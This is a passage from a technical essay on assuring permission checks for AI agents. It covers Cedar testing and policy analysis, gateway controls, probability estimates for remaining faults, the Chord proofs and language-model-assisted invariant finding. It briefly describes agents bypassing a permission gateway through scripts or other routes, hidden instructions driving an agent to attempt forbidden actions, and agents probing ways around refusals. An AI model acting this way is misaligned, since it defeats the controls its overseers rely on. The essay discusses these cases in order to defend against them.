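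Trace validation covers only recorded runs, and Kuppe stresses that these need to be diverse. For the mail system, a hundred ordinary deliveries would be less useful than a few runs in which the user revokes the grant at different points: while the system is issuing the worker's grant, while the request is waiting, and just before the message goes out.

### Testing Cedar against a proved model

The part of a permission system that decides whether to allow a request can be tested much more heavily, because it takes an input and returns an answer. The best-documented example is Cedar, an open-source language for access rules from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies to it and no "forbid" policy does.

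*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers wrote Cedar's core twice. The first version is a model of about 1,700 lines in Lean. They proved properties of this model, such as that a "forbid" policy always overrides a "permit" policy and that the order of policies does not matter. These proofs cover any number of policies. The production version is about 15,700 lines of Rust, and some of that code, such as the part that reads policy text, has no counterpart in the model.

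Nobody has proved that the Rust code matches the model. Instead, the developers use differential testing, which gives both versions the same random policies, data and requests and compares their answers. Where there is no model, they test properties of the Rust code directly. Each method found different faults:

| Method | Faults found |
|---|---|
| Trying to prove properties of the model | 4 |
| Comparing the Rust code with the model | 10 |
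| Testing properties of the Rust code directly | 11 |

In one case, the Rust code accepted some unusually written internet addresses that the model rejected. The proofs revealed that the program that checks policies for errors never finished on certain inputs, a fault random testing had missed.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine faults that testing missed. Three occurred only with inputs that the random generator was very unlikely to produce, three involved malformed text that it did not systematically produce, and three were in functions that the tests did not call. One of the nine was in the operation that decides whether a user belongs to a group, which many access rules depend on.

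*Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) says that AWS now runs about 100 million comparisons each night. If the inputs were independent and one in 10 billion revealed a particular fault, a night of testing would have about a 1% chance of finding it, and a year of testing about 97%. If the generator never produces an input that reveals the fault, the tests will never find it.

The number of tests can mislead in the same way as a state count. In a typical run of one early generator, 35.5% of the policy conditions were just "true" or "false", so they tested very little. The developers added a generator that reduced this share to 9.7%.

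Real traffic is another source of inputs. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes a different AWS engine, which its developers compared against 10^15 samples from production. Such samples represent current use well but may include few of the unusual requests a manipulated agent would make.

### Analysing policies without a size bound

Correct software can still enforce a bad policy, so AWS also analyses the policies, using a solver to search for any combination of request and stored data that would violate a stated property. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves in Lean that five such analyses are correct. If an analysis reports that a policy denies every request, the policy does so, and if it reports a request as an exception, the policy does allow that request. Other analyses check whether one set of policies allows everything another does, or whether two sets are equivalent.

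These results hold for any number of users, groups or files. The reason is similar to why five grants are enough to check one step of revocation. A policy's decision can depend on only a limited set of objects, such as the user making the request, the requested file and any groups the policy names. The analysis requires the group memberships of these objects to be consistent. If the solver finds a violation, the analysis removes all the other objects from their groups, which makes the rest of the data consistent without changing the decision.

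The proofs assume that the solver is correct. The production version of the analysis is also written in Rust, so AWS compares it daily with the Lean version. A demonstration tool found possible mistakes, such as redundant policies, in three of eight example applications. Most queries took less than a tenth of a second.

### Cedar as a check on agents' actions

AWS now uses Cedar to control agents. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that checks each request to use a tool and allows or denies it. Administrators can write rules in ordinary English, and a language model translates them into Cedar.

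AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives examples of policy errors that the analysis catches. One policy allows refunds only for customers who are both "Gold" and "Platinum", which is impossible because each customer has one tier. In another, an administrator changes an exception that blocks discounts on limited-edition products so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 units. The analysis reports that the new policy is more permissive, although the extra condition looks stricter. For example, the new policy allows a discounted order of 73 units that the old one blocked.

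Checking that a policy is neither contradictory nor unlimited does not establish that it matches what the administrator wanted. If the language model writes a refund limit of $5,000 instead of $500, the policy will still pass both checks. Somebody who knows the intended rule needs to look at examples of requests that the policy allows and refuses.

The gateway also controls only the traffic that goes through it. An agent's scripts could bypass it, and AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a way to restrict them. The scripts run in a language with no direct access to the computer, and a Cedar policy must permit every operation they perform. This helps only if the agent has no other way to run programs.

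Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so it cannot express a rule such as "spend no more than $5,000 in total". AWS created a second language, Dogwood, for rules that depend on earlier actions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's formal analysis does not work on these rules. It also describes a mistake that such an analysis might be expected to catch. Suppose an agent with a $5,000 limit requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed when each request is checked. The rule would refuse the third if it added up requests instead.

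As with the shared budget, a small exhaustive check can find this mistake if the model treats requesting a transfer and completing it as separate steps.

AWS's *Temporal policies* lists further conditions that a model of these rules should include. The system counts actions within a session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so starting a new session resets the count. Changing one of these history-based rules also ends current sessions, and new sessions start with no history. If an agent's requests pass through a component the customer runs, that component must forward a token that links them to the session. A team could therefore break a working limit by adding a component that doesn't forward it.

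### Matching the evidence to the claim

Each of these methods supports a different part of a claim about the running system. For the claim that no agent can send mail after its grant is revoked, the parts are as follows:

| What has to be true | Suitable evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The rules prevent it for any number of agents | A proof, or a bounded check with a cutoff | The rules omit a relevant event |
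| The written policy matches the intention | Policy analysis and human review of examples | The reviewer overlooks a case |
| The decision code follows the rules | Differential testing against a proved model | The tests never generate the critical input |
| Events happen in an order that the model allows | Trace validation | The fault occurs only in unrecorded runs |
| The software resists a known attack | A test made from a counterexample | A different attack works |
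| Every route to the mail server passes the check | Restricting the agent's access and trying to bypass it | Nobody tries the route that works |

More evidence for one row does not make up for a lack of evidence for another. For example, a hundred million nightly comparisons would not reveal an unguarded mail server, and a faulty decision would still be faulty if every route around the check were blocked. A designer who has already proved the rules will usually learn more from recording a few revocations and trying to bypass the check than from adding another agent to the model.

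The proof remains valid until the rules change, but a software update can invalidate the tests and traces, and a new tool can open another route to the mail server. Cedar's developers rerun their comparisons every day and test each change against a saved set of past inputs. An agent deployment's connections need similar regular testing, including a new attempt to bypass the permission check whenever someone adds a tool.

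## Writing down how much confidence the check gives

After checking a model and testing the software, a designer has to tell other people what the results support. A complete claim has six parts: the property, the model, the bounds, whether the search finished, the argument for extending the result to larger sizes, and the evidence about the running system. The designer can also estimate the chance that a fault remains, but the estimate depends on two figures that nobody knows precisely.

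### Rewriting an overstated claim

Fernandez's abstract says that two-agent safety in the Agent Control Protocol "is verified at the correct ledger bound", and cites 4.3 billion states. The same results, set out in six parts, look like this:

| Part | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Property | The model's invariants, such as the rule that an agent enters cooldown only after enough denials. Some of the others cannot fail, and none covers narrowing. |
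| Model | A checkpoint that scores requests, counts them and records its decisions in a ledger. |
| Bounds | Two agents, six ledger entries, a clock that stops at seven and a flood threshold of four. |
| Search | Finished after 27.6 million distinct states, with no invariant violated but one liveness violation. A search with eleven ledger entries filled the disk after covering roughly one state in 1,500. |
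| Larger sizes | Each agent has its own counter and cooldown, so adding agents should make no difference. Fernandez has not proved this, and the finished search never has both agents at the flood threshold. |
| Running system | The searches give no evidence about the checkpoint's software. |

This version is less impressive, but it shows what to do next, which is to prove that agents cannot affect each other.

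### The chance that a fault remains

Let p be the chance, before the check, that the design violates the property at some size. Let r be the chance that a design with such a fault fails within the bounds. Suppose p is 0.5 and r is 0.9. Out of 1,000 designs, 500 are faulty, and the check catches 450 of them. The other 50 pass, along with the 500 correct designs, so 50 of the 550 designs that pass are faulty, or about 9%. In general, the chance of a fault after a clean check is

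p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

| Chance of a fault before the check | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 29% | 7% |

If the property cannot fail in the model, r is zero and a clean result leaves the chance of a fault unchanged. A proof for every size has the same effect as setting r to 1, at least for faults in the model.

A high value of p is reasonable for a new design, because Zheng and colleagues found at least one violated invariant in each of the five published agent protocols they checked.

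### Why detection rates for faults do not give r

The experiments with planted faults measured the share of faults that a small check catches, but r is the share of faulty designs that fail the check. Suppose a design has three faults and the check has a 95% chance of catching each one independently. The check then misses all three in only one of every 8,000 such designs. That puts r above 99.9%, so passing the first check is very good evidence that a design has no faults.

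However, designers usually fix what the check finds and run it again, as in the earlier example of twenty mistakes. The chance that at least one of the three original faults survives this process is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. A clean result after fixes is therefore much weaker evidence than a clean result on the first run.

Faults are also correlated. A model that treats delegation as a single step hides every fault in which a revocation arrives partway through. Suppose an omission like this hides all three faults in one design out of 20, and the check finds all three in the others. Each fault still has a 95% detection rate, but the results change:

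| How the faults behave | First check misses all three | At least one remains after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01% | 14% |
| Found or missed together | 5% | 5% |

A second model written by another team adds only limited confidence, because people tend to make similar mistakes. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

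### When the remaining fault is rare

Testing and ordinary use tend to reveal common faults first. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

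For a permission system, the chance that a fault exists matters more than how often normal use would trigger it, because failures don't happen only by accident. An attacker can search for a fault, for example by running a model checker on the published rules with larger bounds, and then use the same sequence of steps repeatedly. An agent that keeps trying ways around a refusal is also searching, though less systematically.

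### What a clean record supports

Littlewood and Strigini show how little a long period without failures proves. Suppose an assessor starts with no view about how often a system fails and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A permission system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. It would need to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure to have an even chance of running for another billion. The calculation also assumes that future use will resemble past use, which is false if someone starts attacking the system.

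A bounded exhaustive check avoids this problem within its bounds because it covers every sequence, however rare. But the designer still needs past experience to estimate p and r. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule, if a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses and nothing else is known, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

The same rule can give a value for r. If eight permission designs that turned out to be faulty all failed a small check, the rule would support a value of 0.9, and 48 such designs would support 0.98. The collection would also have to resemble the new design and include faults that are hard to find. None of the experiments on small bounds used permission systems for AI agents, so 0.9 and 0.98 are only assumptions. A designer should report the range they produce, which is a 2% to 29% chance of a remaining fault when p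 is between 0.5 and 0.8.

### The chance that a permission check is perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show how to use this kind of estimate. They consider systems with two safety mechanisms, either of which can prevent an accident. One is complex and will sometimes fail, while the other is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail in a way that matters. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where a complex computer system and a much simpler hard-wired system can each shut down the reactor.

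Let P_A be the chance that the complex mechanism fails when needed, and P_B the chance that the simple one is imperfect. An accident requires both, so its probability is at most P_A × P_B, apart from causes that affect both mechanisms. If C is the chance of such a common cause, the bound becomes

C + P_A × P_B.

Assessors cannot normally multiply the failure rates of two mechanisms, because both may fail in the same difficult situations. Multiplying works here because imperfection is a property of the whole mechanism and does not vary between situations. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for P_A and 1 in 100 for P_B, which gives a total of 1 in 50,000. They consider values of P_B between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for thoroughly checked software.

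An agent and its permission system can be treated in the same way, because a forbidden action happens only if the agent attempts it and the permission system allows it. If the agent attempts a forbidden action in one of every 1,000 tasks and the permission system has a 2% chance of being faulty, the product is again 1 in 50,000. A mistaken policy is a common cause of failure in both, since the agent may follow it and the permission system will allow the result. If the chance of such a mistake is 1 in 1,000, it is 50 times as large as that product and makes up most of the risk.

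The product also gives little assurance against an attacker. If hidden instructions can make the agent attempt the forbidden action every time, P_A is 1 and the bound is at least 2%. This figure must also cover faults in the software and its connections, not just faults in the model.

Littlewood and Rushby say that if the final assessment reveals a fault in the supposedly perfect mechanism, developers must replace the whole mechanism rather than repair it, although repairs earlier in development may be acceptable.

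### How the Chord protocol reached a general proof

The history of Chord shows how checking small cases can lead to a proof for every size. Chord is a protocol from 2001 that lets computers find each other and share data without a central server. The computers, called nodes, form a ring in order of their identifiers, and each keeps a list of the next few nodes in the ring. Nodes can join, leave or fail at any time, and the protocol should eventually repair the ring.

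Chord's designers advertised its "provable correctness" and listed seven invariants. *It Takes a Village* (2025) recounts how a simple Alloy model later showed that none of the seven holds. Even the starting state, a single node, was wrong. If two others joined, their lists of nodes could contain only the first one, and if it then failed, the other two could not find each other.

Pamela Zave, who found these faults, spent several more years looking for a correct version. Zave (2015), in *How to Make Chord Correct*, gave a mostly automated proof, but it assumed that a few nodes would never leave. Zave (2016), in *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces*, removed this assumption with an invariant in two parts:

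- Every node's list contains at least one live node.
- There are more "principal" nodes than entries in a list, where a principal node is a live node that no list skips.

A list that went all the way around the ring would have to include every principal node, and no list is long enough to do that, so the ring stays in order. Lists usually have two to five entries, so three to six principal nodes are enough to protect a network of millions of nodes. The invariant looks nothing like the seven properties that Chord's designers claimed.

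Zave proved by hand that the invariant holds for any number of nodes, and checked the same theorems in Alloy with up to nine nodes. While Zave was developing the model, increasing the number of nodes from five to six revealed many new counterexamples, but seven or more revealed none. Zave therefore considered the final bounds "more than adequate". A designer who had stopped at five would have accepted faulty drafts. The hand proof also had a mistake in one step, which Zave corrects on a web page that is also called *How to Make Chord Correct*.

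The choice of property was a bigger problem than the bounds. Brunel, Chemouil and Tawa modelled Zave's version in *Analyzing the Fundamental Liveness Property of the Chord Protocol* and checked directly whether the network is always eventually repaired. Within seconds, they found a four-node counterexample in which one node keeps a pointer to a failed node and the repair steps repeat forever without removing it. Zave had used Alloy to check that some step could always change an unrepaired network, but not that these changes would eventually repair it. Zave confirmed that the invariant was true but too weak to prove the protocol correct.

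Brunel and colleagues added a step that clears such pointers and found no further counterexamples. *Mechanically Verifying the Fundamental Liveness Property of the Chord Protocol* then gave a machine-checked proof that a network with any number of nodes eventually repairs itself. The designer of a permission system could make a similar mistake by proving that no agent gains extra authority and assuming that revoked agents therefore stop.

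### Finding invariants with less work

Zave describes the search for Chord's invariant as "very long and arduous", but software can now do much of this work. Tools such as I4 and IC3PO find an invariant for a small instance and generalise it to any number of participants. *Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference for Distributed Protocols in TLA+* (2022) describes Endive, which works directly on TLA+ models. Endive found an invariant for an industrial-scale protocol that lets a group of database servers change its membership safely. However, some of these earlier tools accept only a restricted form of logic, and Endive needs the user to supply the conditions from which it builds an invariant.

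Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, use a language model to suggest the conditions. One of their examples is a protocol in which several machines agree on whether to commit or abort a transaction. A machine may abort only if a flag records that some machine voted no or failed. This rule holds in every reachable state, but the invariant needs further conditions to exclude unreachable states in which a machine has received the abort signal but the flag is unset.

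When Cao and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the complete invariant, it failed 44 times before running out of time. Many of its conditions were correct, but each attempt included some that were too strong, and the checker's feedback did not show which ones. Breaking the task into smaller steps worked much better:

1. A checker finds a state that satisfies all the conditions so far but can lead to a violation in one step.
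2. The language model suggests conditions that would exclude this state.
3. The checker rejects any suggestion that would also exclude a state the system can reach.
4. The process repeats until no dangerous state remains.

This took 171 seconds and two calls to the language model, and produced eight extra conditions. Cao and colleagues tried the method on 29 protocols, found invariants for small instances of all of them, and then proved every invariant for all sizes. They say experts have often needed weeks or months to find such invariants.

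The 171 seconds do not include the final proof, but language models can help with that too. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2025) describes a method in which a model splits each claim into simpler ones until a proof checker can confirm them automatically. On 119 theorems, some about distributed protocols, this consistently worked better than asking the model for a complete proof at once. Newer language models are better than those used in both studies, so the work probably takes less effort now.

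The proof checker rejects incorrect steps, so a language model's mistakes cannot make a false theorem pass. They can still lead to a correct proof about the wrong system, for example if the language model also writes the specification and leaves out the possibility that a message arrives late. Somebody therefore has to read the property and the system model, even if nobody reads the proof.

### Which step to take next

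For a small check that has passed, this order is likely to give the most assurance for the effort:

| Order | Step | What it adds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Break the model on purpose | Shows that the check can detect the faults it is meant to find | Low |
| 2 | Finish the search | Covers every case within the bounds | Low to moderate, but may require a simpler model |
| 3 | Prove an inductive invariant | Covers every size and any number of steps | Low for simple rules, and falling for complex ones |
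| 4 | Establish a cutoff | Covers every number of participants | Low if a published theorem fits, otherwise high |
| 5 | Monitor the system as it runs | Can catch faults in the software and events missing from the model | Moderate and continuing |
| 6 | Raise the bounds | Increases r by an unknown amount | Rises steeply |
| 7 | Sample larger sizes at random | May find faults beyond the bounds | Low, but a clean result adds little |

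Raising the bounds comes late because each increase can add much more checking time than the last. With runs limited to ten states, one of the methods Brunel and colleagues used took 69 seconds to check the repaired Chord protocol with four nodes, 18 minutes with five and more than three hours with six. With seven, it did not finish within the five-hour limit. Modelling attackers slows checking further. In *Verifying the Liveness of Eventually-Synchronous BFT Consensus Protocols*, Losa found TLC too slow for a protocol with malicious participants because they can do so many things at each step. Raising the bounds is still worthwhile if the model is small or if the last increase revealed new faults.

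Monitoring ranks above larger bounds because it can also catch differences between the software and the model.

A monitor should check for the harm itself. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines in 2005 because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge gave the right commands, but a fault stopped them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed.

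In the mail example, the monitor should check each outgoing message at the mail server against the list of revoked grants. If it only read the permission system's log, it would miss messages sent by another route. It should also be able to block messages independently of the permission system, since an alarm raised after a message is sent cannot recall it.
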